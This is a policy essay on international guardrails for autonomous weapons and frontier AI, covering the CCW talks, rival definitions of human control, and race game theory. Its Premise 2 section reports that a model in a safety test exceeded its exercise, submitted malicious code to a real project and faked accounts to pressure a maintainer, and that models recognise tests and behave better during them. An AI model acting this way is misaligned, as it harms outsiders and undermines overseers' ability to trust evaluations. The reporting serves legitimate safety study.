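# AI Safety Guardrails and American Technological Leadership in the Policy of US Allies

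## Background: the dispute over rules for autonomous AI

Governments disagree about whether international law should require people to keep control of artificial intelligence that acts on its own. The oldest part of this dispute concerns weapons. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that bans or limits certain weapons, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules for weapons that choose and attack their own targets. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not. Several American allies have resisted binding rules, at this conference or in earlier rounds. The parties agreed to work for two more years on a text, without deciding whether it would be legally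 binding.

Washington is open to some rules. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quoted a working paper of 4 November in which the United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding text. American officials argued in the paper that states could adopt and update such a text faster than a treaty, and that it would be wrong to "hamper responsible innovation" in weapons that might spare civilians. The paper reflects a wider policy under President Donald Trump, who has made winning the AI race against China a top economic and security priority (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). In September 2026, he dismissed the need for international guardrails.

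American allies buy American chips, software and weapons, and most of them count on American forces for their defence. Many also want international rules that Washington opposes. Must an ally choose between those rules and access to American technology and protection?

### Weapons, targeting software and AI agents

Politicians and campaigners use "autonomous AI" for systems that have little in common, so an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

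An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A simple and fairly old example is the Israeli-made Harpy. A crew launches it towards an area where it expects enemy air defences, and the Harpy circles until its sensor picks up the right type of radar signal, then dives into the transmitter. The crew chooses the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, worries about this lack of human choice over the specific target. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), written by ICRC staff, warns that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

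Sources disagree about how common such weapons are. The ICRC describes them as already a reality and spreading fast, and Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of groups that campaigns for a treaty, pointed to their use in Ukraine. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) was more cautious, reporting that activists speak of drones striking independently in select instances but that such use is not yet widespread. Some of the disagreement may come from what people count. If jamming cuts the radio link and a drone keeps flying at the tank its pilot picked, the drone finishes the attack alone but did not select the target.

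A decision-support system proposes targets or actions to a person, who decides whether to act. The Israeli military has used one in Gaza called the Gospel, which sifts intelligence data and recommends sites to strike; the military says an analyst reviews each recommendation. Stop Killer Robots cited reports linking military AI more broadly to serious harm to civilians in American operations in Iran and Israeli ones in Gaza. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not cover decision-support software, because a person still makes the decision, at least formally. Campaigners sometimes blur the difference. After the Geneva conference, Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, spoke of "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026), although much of the AI in that cycle is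 decision support.

Frontier AI agents are a separate category. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and an agent is such a model set up to pursue a goal through many steps by itself, writing code and operating other software. It need not have been built for war. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The agent did most of the work, and people intervened at only a few points.

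That was misuse, since people gave the agent its goal. Governments also fear loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that the government's AI Security Institute thinks AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. ABC News noted that the institute is not certain of this. Burnham added that the prospect of AI systems building better models without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

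Diplomats discuss these systems in different forums. A group of government experts under the CCW deals with autonomous weapons. States discuss wider military uses of AI, including decision support, in the UN General Assembly and at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce voluntary declarations. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) suggested that states may be missing a chance to align the two sets of talks. For frontier AI, governments have relied mainly on a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and Britain now wants the G20 group of large economies to take up the subject.

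As a result, a government can be cautious in one forum and ambitious in another. Britain did not join the 42 states that declared in September 2025 that draft rules on autonomous weapons were ready to negotiate. The British campaign group Article 36 complained about this in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Fourteen months after the declaration, Burnham made human control of AI the main aim of Britain's year at the head of the G20.

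### How states make and block rules

A binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties, but only for the states that join it. States adopted the CCW in 1980 as a framework for weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has five protocols, each with rules for one category of weapon. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) gives blinding lasers as an example. Before the Geneva conference, seven countries proposed a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons. If the United States declined to ratify it, American forces would have no duties under it. Washington uses this to argue against a treaty, saying that allies and adversaries would end up under separate legal regimes.

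The United States prefers voluntary agreements, which record what states intend to do without binding them legally. At the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023, it presented a Political Declaration that Breaking Defense (2023), a defence news site, described as non-binding best practices and principles based on Pentagon policy. The declaration is weaker than the proposed weapons protocol but broader, because it covers all military uses of AI. American officials argued that this breadth was an advantage. They feared that a treaty on autonomous weapons would hamper the countries that complied while ignoring the danger of faulty algorithms elsewhere in the armed forces.

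The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can stop an agreement, and texts tend towards what the most reluctant party will accept. In Geneva, for instance, some countries objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference president, Julien Thoni, announced an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument instead. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, but such resolutions are not binding.

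It also makes governments' positions hard to judge. Once Russia had refused a word, any other government that disliked it could stay quiet. The News International attributed the weak outcome to Russia's opposition, whereas Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, blamed both Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so this division of blame deserves some caution, but one state's refusal does not show that the others were content.

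Counts of supporters also need careful reading. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave its tally halfway through the Geneva conference. Edwards reported that the coalition puts worldwide support at 130 countries. The CCW has fewer parties than that, so the figure must include countries with no say in its decisions. The coalition counts only a little over 70 countries as ready to move forward with negotiations.

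International humanitarian law, the existing law of armed conflict, obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and forbids attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. The CCW's expert group, which has agreed eleven guiding principles, works mainly within this law, as the United States stressed in a 2024 submission to the UN. Few governments doubt that the law covers autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it is enough. In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), the United States called it a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons, and it held to that view in 2026. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants new prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

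The American argument that existing law is sufficient for autonomous weapons does not apply to frontier AI, because the law of armed conflict does not govern an agent that breaks into a company's network in peacetime. A government that accepts the argument for drones would need another reason to oppose rules for general-purpose agents.

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before supplying a technology to foreigners. Since October 2022, for example, American companies have needed licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Export controls also affect allies, because American rules can still apply to a component after it is built into a product elsewhere. An ally that builds a drone with American parts may need the US government's permission to sell it to a third country.

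### Timeline

- November 2013 to May 2014: CCW parties agree to discuss autonomous weapons and hold a first meeting of experts, at which, Stop Killer Robots (2014) recorded, a call for a pre-emptive ban was central to the discussion.
- February 2023: The Netherlands hosts the first REAIM summit in The Hague, where the United States presents its Political Declaration on military AI.
- November 2023: The United States, China, Britain and other governments sign a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park.
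- February 2025: The United States and Britain refuse to sign the closing statement of the AI summit in Paris.
- February 2026: Spain hosts the third REAIM summit in A Coruña.
- November 2026: The Geneva conference agrees to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons over two years, and nine days later Burnham proposes a "Manchester compact" on AI for the G20 to sign in 2027.

### Allies and middle powers

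A middle power, as a working definition, is a state with real diplomatic, economic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia all fit this definition and have defence treaties with the United States. Brazil fits too, though it depends far less on American protection. Israel has no mutual defence treaty with the United States but relies heavily on it for arms, and is an ally in the ordinary sense.

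These governments have not acted as a bloc, which shows that dependence on the United States does not by itself determine a government's position. At an earlier round of the CCW talks, Australia, Israel and South Korea joined the United States and Russia in opposing work on a new treaty, a political declaration or any other new measure, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations. France and Germany belong to the American-led NATO alliance, as Britain does, but they backed the September 2025 statement that Britain did not join. Belgium, another NATO member, was one of the seven sponsors of the proposed protocol.

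An ally's refusal to sign does not prove that Washington applied pressure. Australia, Israel and South Korea have their own armed forces and arms industries, which may want autonomous weapons for reasons unrelated to the alliance. In Paris, British officials said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, and these may have been their real reasons. A vote alongside the United States is therefore weak evidence of a forced choice. The evidence would be stronger if Washington had made chips, weapons or military protection conditional on an ally staying out of an agreement, or if an ally had stayed out because it expected such a condition.

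## What "human control" would require

Nearly every government, including those that oppose new law, says that people must stay in control of autonomous weapons, but governments disagree about what a person must know, decide or be able to do. Russia told the other CCW parties in September 2026 that human control helps to ensure compliance with humanitarian law, but that each state should choose its forms and methods. The statement appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Under Russia's approach, a state could accept a rule requiring human control without changing anything about its weapons.

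### The competing formulas

Campaigners and many states ask for "meaningful human control", as in Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026). The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, uses "appropriate levels of human judgment". The CCW's expert group tried several wordings, including one in its running draft, *Rolling text* (2025), before adopting a report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

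| Text | Wording | What the words apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots, March 2026 | Accountability is possible only "if there is meaningful human control over weapons systems" | The weapon in use |
| US directive, January 2023 | Commanders and operators must be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The weapon's design |
| Expert group's draft, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for lawful use | The weapon's use and effects |
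| Expert group's report, September 2026 | "Control and human judgment", to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict | The weapon's use and effects |

"Meaningful" sets a minimum, but its supporters have never agreed exactly where that minimum lies. A person who presses a button with no idea what the weapon will strike would fall below it, though the formula need not require anyone to steer the weapon until impact. The ICRC, which kept the phrase in the title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), told the expert group that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. This statement comes from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the September debate on the wording.

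The word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive sets no minimum. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023, and an article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, treats the 2023 version as current American policy. The phrase is flexible enough to cover both a torpedo and a drone swarm, which is useful to the Pentagon because it buys both. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, complained that the Pentagon had kept the old phrase and missed a chance to clear up its ambiguity. Breaking Defense published a comment at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

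Other parts of the directive are more concrete. The US Department of Defense requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, and it requires the weapons to have performed reliably under realistic conditions. A badly tested weapon could therefore fall short of the American policy even if its operator had plenty of time to think.

The expert group's final wording contains both "control" and "judgment", but "human" now modifies only "judgment". Israel supported the change because "human judgment and control" could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that armed forces use. Pakistan objected that the new order encourages the idea that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of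 Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had asked the group to link "human" to both words. Greece was less worried because the draft then under discussion also explained that humans exercise the control, directly or indirectly.

The United States had also proposed that people should give effect to their judgments, including through measures taken before they use the weapon. Pakistan welcomed this but asked what giving effect requires, and this disagreement matters more than the one over word order. If giving effect requires only care, a commander who plans diligently has done enough, whatever the weapon can do afterwards, but if it requires capacity, the commander must also be able to act on a new judgment.

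A commander might check an area, find no civilians and launch a weapon that will search it for an hour. If a column of ambulances arrives twenty minutes later, the commander cannot respond without a way to recall or restrict the weapon. Norway wanted people to keep the ability to respond when changing circumstances require a fresh assessment. Singapore feared that such wording would demand constant human control. Norway replied that it would require only that a person be able to act when the law called for a new judgment.

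The adopted report did not settle what human control requires. Shortly before its adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control (United Nations). A government that holds this view can endorse the report without changing its current practice.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

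Many supporters of new rules favour what diplomats call the two-tier approach. States would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, and perhaps all those that target people, and put conditions on the rest. Switzerland told the expert group that it would judge the text partly by whether it kept this structure, according to another United Nations transcript.

The December 2025 draft would prohibit weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. It would also prohibit the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. Human Rights Watch pointed out that these provisions largely repeat existing law. The UN General Assembly has likewise reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. A government that considers existing law sufficient therefore gives up little by accepting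 such prohibitions.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would go further. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed to prohibit those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". A sensor may recognise the shape of a soldier, but the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded. The ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon could be used without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also feared that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire these weapons. Neither the July 2026 draft nor the chair's 3 September list of changes included such a ban. Human Rights Watch wanted the ban but was willing to leave it for treaty negotiations.

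The draft's conditions for other weapons were more practical:

- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- no significant change to the mission by the system itself without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.

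None of these conditions has a numerical limit. The ICRC noted that the text set no maximum area or time, and argued that states should therefore treat all the conditions as required and vary only the details. Israel called them practical tools that a state may not need in every situation, and said that the United States and South Korea understood them similarly. Canada also did not regard them as cumulative obligations. If Israel's reading prevails, the conditions will be only advisory, and the two-tier approach will add little to existing law beyond a useful checklist.

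### What the expert group took out

The text lost several provisions before adoption. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that a draft of November 2024 would have prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025 the draft said only that such judgement and control "is needed". Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit prohibition. A prohibition would bar states from using weapons that lack human control, whereas the later wording gave states an aim and a list of measures.

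The December 2025 draft also dropped an earlier call for the effects of these weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Human Rights Watch objected that human control cannot be meaningful without these characteristics. Even with an off switch, a commander needs predictable effects to judge an attack before launch, and investigators need traceable and explainable effects to work out afterwards why a weapon struck a clinic, for example, and whether a person or a faulty sensor was to blame.

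However, a strict demand for explanation might rule out a system that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, because image-recognition software can perform reliably in thousands of trials even when nobody can fully explain an individual result. The words also lack a settled legal meaning. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, acknowledged in September that some delegations did not accept certain terms in the text, apparently these, as agreed concepts in humanitarian law.

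According to the ICRC, the requirement was back in the draft by July 2026, this time for the operation and functioning of the weapons. On 3 September the chair kept the disputed passage and added clarifications. In den Bosch summarised the adopted report the following week and mentioned a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, but did not use any of the four words.

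The July draft also stopped restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC wanted the restriction back because other targets can change status. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. At the September session, the chair suggested wording that dropped the limit on the number of engagements. Norway wanted the limit restored, since requiring fresh authorisation after a set number of strikes is a simple way to keep a weapon within its commander's intentions.

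On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair thought "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced further deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. According to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, the result lacked wording on human control and protection.

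Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the adopted text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, though the text did not reflect all the progress made.

### A ship's gun and a munition that hunts radar

Many warships carry a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds. Singapore cited air defence when it told the expert group that a person could not intervene meaningfully in so short a time.

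All three formulas permit the gun in ordinary use. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode, the targets are missiles, the area is small, and someone on board can turn the gun off. Together these limits can amount to meaningful human control even though nobody approves each shot. In American terms this is an operator-supervised weapon, which Just Security, a website on law and security, compares to having a "human on the loop". The adopted UN text also covers the gun because its definition, as the chair explained, depends on what a system can do and not on its primary purpose. This does not mean the gun is prohibited. The crew would have to be much more careful if it left the gun in automatic mode near a busy airport.

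The Harpy, the radar-hunting munition described earlier, is a harder case. Under the chair's explanation, it falls within the UN definition because the munition itself picks the particular radar from a class of targets. That reasoning would not cover a weapon sent against one formation that military staff had already identified.

Military radars are military objectives by nature, so the Harpy passes the ICRC's test for target type. Area and duration matter more. A munition that searches a circle with a two-kilometre radius for ten minutes covers about 13 square kilometres, and its crew may know fairly well what is there. If the radius is 20 kilometres and the munition flies for six hours, the area is a hundred times larger and the search lasts 36 times as long, so a radar may have moved beside a hospital since the crew last checked.

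"Meaningful human control" could allow the short search and forbid the long one, particularly if the crew cannot recall the munition. The American formula could allow both if the munition has passed its tests and the commander has used appropriate care. The UN position depends on the unsettled issue of capacity, and may allow the long search if an assessment before launch is enough. The long search would be doubtful under Norway's approach. The December 2025 draft was lenient on recall, accepting self-destruction as an alternative to timely deactivation. Self-destruction stops a munition from searching indefinitely, but it does not protect ambulances that arrive halfway through the flight.

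### A thousand approvals an hour

Suppose a decision-support system proposes 1,000 targets an hour and one operator must accept or reject each. The operator has at most 3.6 seconds for each decision. If a proper check takes five minutes, the army needs at least 84 people reviewing at once to keep up. If one proposal in ten is wrong and a hurried operator catches half of the errors, 50 wrong targets are approved every hour.

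A person makes every decision here, but probably has less control than the crew of the ship's gun. In 3.6 seconds, the operator cannot examine the intelligence, look for civilians nearby or weigh the expected harm. Operators also tend to trust a machine's suggestions, a problem known as automation bias. "Meaningful human control", as campaigners use the term, would rule out this arrangement. At the September session, Nigeria similarly warned against "nominal or ineffective human involvement" in autonomous weapons.

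The other formulas are weaker on this case. The December 2025 draft defined an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. An operator's click is an intervention, so the definition would probably exclude the system, and the draft's measures against automation bias would not apply to it. The American directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, in which a person chooses the targets, but excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover targeting software that only produces a list. If the software is part of a weapon, the directive applies, but it does not specify whether 3.6 seconds allows an appropriate level of judgment.

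Existing humanitarian law, including the duty to take precautions, still applies to the strikes. But if a treaty on autonomous weapons covered machines that fire by themselves but not rapid approval by a human, armed forces could avoid its rules by adding an operator who approves everything.

### An AI agent that designs its successor

Suppose an AI company asks an agent to build the next version of the model that the agent runs on. The agent writes the training code, chooses the data and tests the result, and engineers approve the release. If the agent changes 100,000 lines of code and a reviewer can read 300 lines an hour, reading them all once takes more than eight working weeks. The engineers may instead rely on tests, some of which the agent designed.

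No standard from the weapons debate restricts this project. The agent does not select or attack targets, so the UN definition does not cover it. The American directive excludes systems that are not weapons. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it would not cover an agent that breaks into computer networks. The phrase "meaningful human control" could still be used, but it would need a new definition for software development. A signature on a release form would surely not be enough if the engineers did not understand what they were releasing.

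Controlling a weapon means controlling one use of force. A commander can limit where a munition flies, how long it searches and what it may hit. If it strikes the wrong target, such as the wrong radar, it may kill people, but these limits contain the damage, and the munition does not build other munitions.

Human control of a frontier model means that its developers can correct or stop it. A model can run as thousands of copies in different data centres, so geographic limits do little to contain it. If developers miss a harmful tendency in a model, it may pass that tendency on to a successor it trains. Testing is also less reliable than it is for a gun, because a capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it than afterwards. Even an off switch works only if people realise they need it and the agent has not disabled it or copied itself elsewhere.

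The closest provision in the weapons texts bars a system from significantly changing its own mission without a person's intervention. Israel wanted to replace that condition with a ban on changes that would violate humanitarian law, arguing that lawful updates could be made within limits set beforehand. This is at least arguable for a weapon with a narrow task. But an agent that designs its successor can change the capabilities and goals that the limits were meant to contain, and humanitarian law provides no standard for judging whether a civilian model has changed safely.

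Both problems can also arise in one machine. If an army put a frontier model in a drone, the commander could restrict the drone to a small area for ten minutes, but only the developer could correct a fault in the model. A rule for frontier AI would therefore have to apply mainly to developers, before they train and release a model. Human oversight is one of the four principles in Britain's proposed Manchester compact, but the weapons talks have produced no ready definition of what a developer would have to do.

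## The case for international guardrails

Campaigners for a weapons treaty stress civilian deaths and accountability, while the British government stresses loss of control over frontier AI. Put together, their case for international guardrails has five premises:

1. Autonomous AI can cause grave harm that crosses borders.
2. Present methods of controlling it are not reliable enough.
3. A state acting alone will protect people too little, because caution costs it ground to rivals.
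4. Existing law leaves gaps, above all over who answers for a machine's error.
5. Rules are easier to agree before a technology is in wide use.

Unreliable control is a greater worry for frontier AI, and accountability for weapons, so the argument may support different rules for each.

### Premise 1: Autonomous AI can cause grave harm that crosses borders

The best evidence comes from cyberattacks. In April 2026 two British ministers warned business leaders that new AI models were becoming capable of work that used to need rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). That month an attack forced the country's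 work and pensions ministry to take services offline. The investigation was unfinished, but Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). An attacker can sit in one country, rent computers in a second and use a model made in a third, so no government can solve the problem by regulating only its own companies.

A single autonomous weapon usually does its damage in one place, so other countries have more to fear from escalation and from the spread of such weapons, which worries the ICRC. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. These arguments are informed conjecture,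 and the paper cites analysts who are less worried.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI, however large its effects, is a normal technology like electricity or the internet, not a separate and potentially superintelligent species. Normal technologies can still hurt people abroad, and some already have international rules. Governments have had international safety standards for aircraft since the 1940s. People who doubt superintelligence can therefore still accept a weaker case for international guardrails, one that supports rules against cyberattacks and accidents but gives little reason to halt whole lines of research.

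### Premise 2: Present methods of control are not reliable enough

Burnham based his November warning on a four-page letter of 29 November from the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests frontier models. His office published the letter the next day. In it, the institute compared how fast AI is improving with how well people can control it. Woollacott reported that the institute had earlier found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then are improving faster still.

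The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute as writing that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute called itself "highly uncertain" about its conclusion that capabilities could outrun oversight. The caution is justified, since a lack of evidence that a method will work is different from evidence that it will fail, and progress on cyber tasks measures only what models can do, not how well people can oversee them.

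A test that went wrong at the AI Security Institute is more direct evidence. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported that no real-world harm followed.

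*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute looked for the causes. The researchers restarted the model just before the attack, in a simulation with no internet connection, and edited its summary of the work so far to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some trials they let the model carry on, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

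Given enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would break the limits and harm a real person. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every trial. Even after the researchers added instructions not to attack in a new section, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. The model often concluded, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found favoured that conclusion, so they suspect "motivated reasoning", probably from a bias towards finishing the task.

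The researchers then ran eight recent models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether other models behaved this way. Six tried at least once to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other four in 8% or fewer.

A defender of present methods could fairly object that the original test was badly set up. The institute's explanation, reported by the Australian news site Cyber Daily, was that a configuration error had left the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers had not thought it necessary to forbid deception, and the institute had switched off safeguards that ordinary users would have had. The follow-up study is also limited because it covers only hacking exercises and relies heavily on the models' own written reasoning. GPT-6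 Astra concluded in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network.

The missing safeguards might well have stopped the July attack. But users also set impossible tasks by mistake and forget to rule things out, and a reliable method of control has to cope with that. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often, but they also recognised more often when they were being tested on staying within limits. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. Until somebody can, a good test result is only weak assurance of how a model will act in use.

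The premise is weaker for weapons, because a ship's gun cannot detect when it is being tested and a commander can limit where and how long a munition searches. But if armed forces put frontier models into weapons, those weapons will also have the problems that the institute found.

### Premise 3: A state acting alone will protect people too little

A government that distrusts current methods of controlling AI could slow its own developers or restrict its own weapons. Supporters of international rules expect it to do too little, because rivals would use the time to get ahead. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

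A simple example shows when this pressure leads to a race. Two states, A and B, each choose to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 10. A state that races alone gains 4 from its lead, and the other loses 4. Racing also risks a disaster that hurts both states equally. The risk is 10% if one state races and 15% if both do, assuming that one reckless project creates most of the danger.

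The table shows each state's expected result, with A's first, for a disaster that lowers each state's result by 20 and for one that lowers it by 60. If A races alone in the first case, its expected result is 10 + 4 − (0.10 × 20) = 12.

| Choices | Disaster costs 20 | Disaster costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A races, B holds back | 12, 4 | 8, 0 |
| A holds back, B races | 4, 12 | 0, 8 |
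| Both race | 7, 7 | 1, 1 |

When the loss from a disaster is 20, A does better by racing whether or not B races. It gets 12 instead of 10 if B holds back, and 7 instead of 4 if B races. B faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get 7, although both would get 10 if they held back.

When a disaster means a loss of 60, A does best by matching B's choice. If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. In this trust dilemma, each state would hold back if it were sure that the other would, but mutual fear can still produce a race that leaves both with 1.

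The change comes when the disaster's harm reaches 40, because a 10% risk of that harm equals the lead's value of 4. Above 80, holding back is best even against a rival that races. The best choice therefore depends on how much a lead is worth, how likely racing is to cause a disaster, how bad the disaster would be, and whether the racer would suffer from it too. Governments act on their beliefs about these facts, so a mistaken belief can start or prevent a race.

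Assurance, such as inspections or shared test results, helps in the trust dilemma. If the loss from a disaster is 60, A should hold back when it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will. If the loss is 45, A would need to be about 78% sure. Assurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. A penalty of more than 2 for racing would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, and a penalty of more than 3 would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.

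The conclusions of published models differ largely because of how the models account for disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by scoring each country on its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A shared disaster does not affect that score, so pausing alone can only lower a country's score.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider the possibility that a catastrophe would do more harm than winning the race would do good. They assume that racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If two states fear that catastrophe enough, a mutual pause becomes stable. Otherwise, racing is the only stable outcome, especially between near-equals, though in some cases the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. A pause is possible under a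 wider range of conditions when winning brings a smaller advantage. Roussel and colleagues concede that this range looks limited at present, though they think it is growing as fear of AI spreads. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

Nobody can measure the harm such a disaster would do. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that we lack clear frameworks for thinking about what would happen if AI systems began to design their successors. But even modest risks can matter. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development brings a higher payoff in every round. Over the whole race, two players who always develop safely can expect 59 each, while two who never do can expect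 68 each, before allowing for the risk of losing everything. Once that risk passes about 13%, both would have done better to develop safely.

Some scholars doubt that there is a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on one, and warn that an American attempt to get there first could provoke one. This weakens the claim that rivals force Washington to hurry. But if fear alone can start the race, an agreement that reduces fear becomes more useful. States can also take some precautions alone, as Britain did when it set up its testing institute without a treaty. The premise is only that such efforts will fall short.

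Rivals are hard to reassure. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might persuade adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise is convincing only if an aggressive government would lose more than it could gain by breaking it, and the gain from a decisive lead might be enormous. Governments also change, so rivals may doubt that a promise will outlast the leader who made it. Patell and Guest think reassurance is easier if rivals are unsure whether AI could bring such a lead. Promises to slow development would face much the same difficulties, which is a good reason to want inspections as well as declarations.

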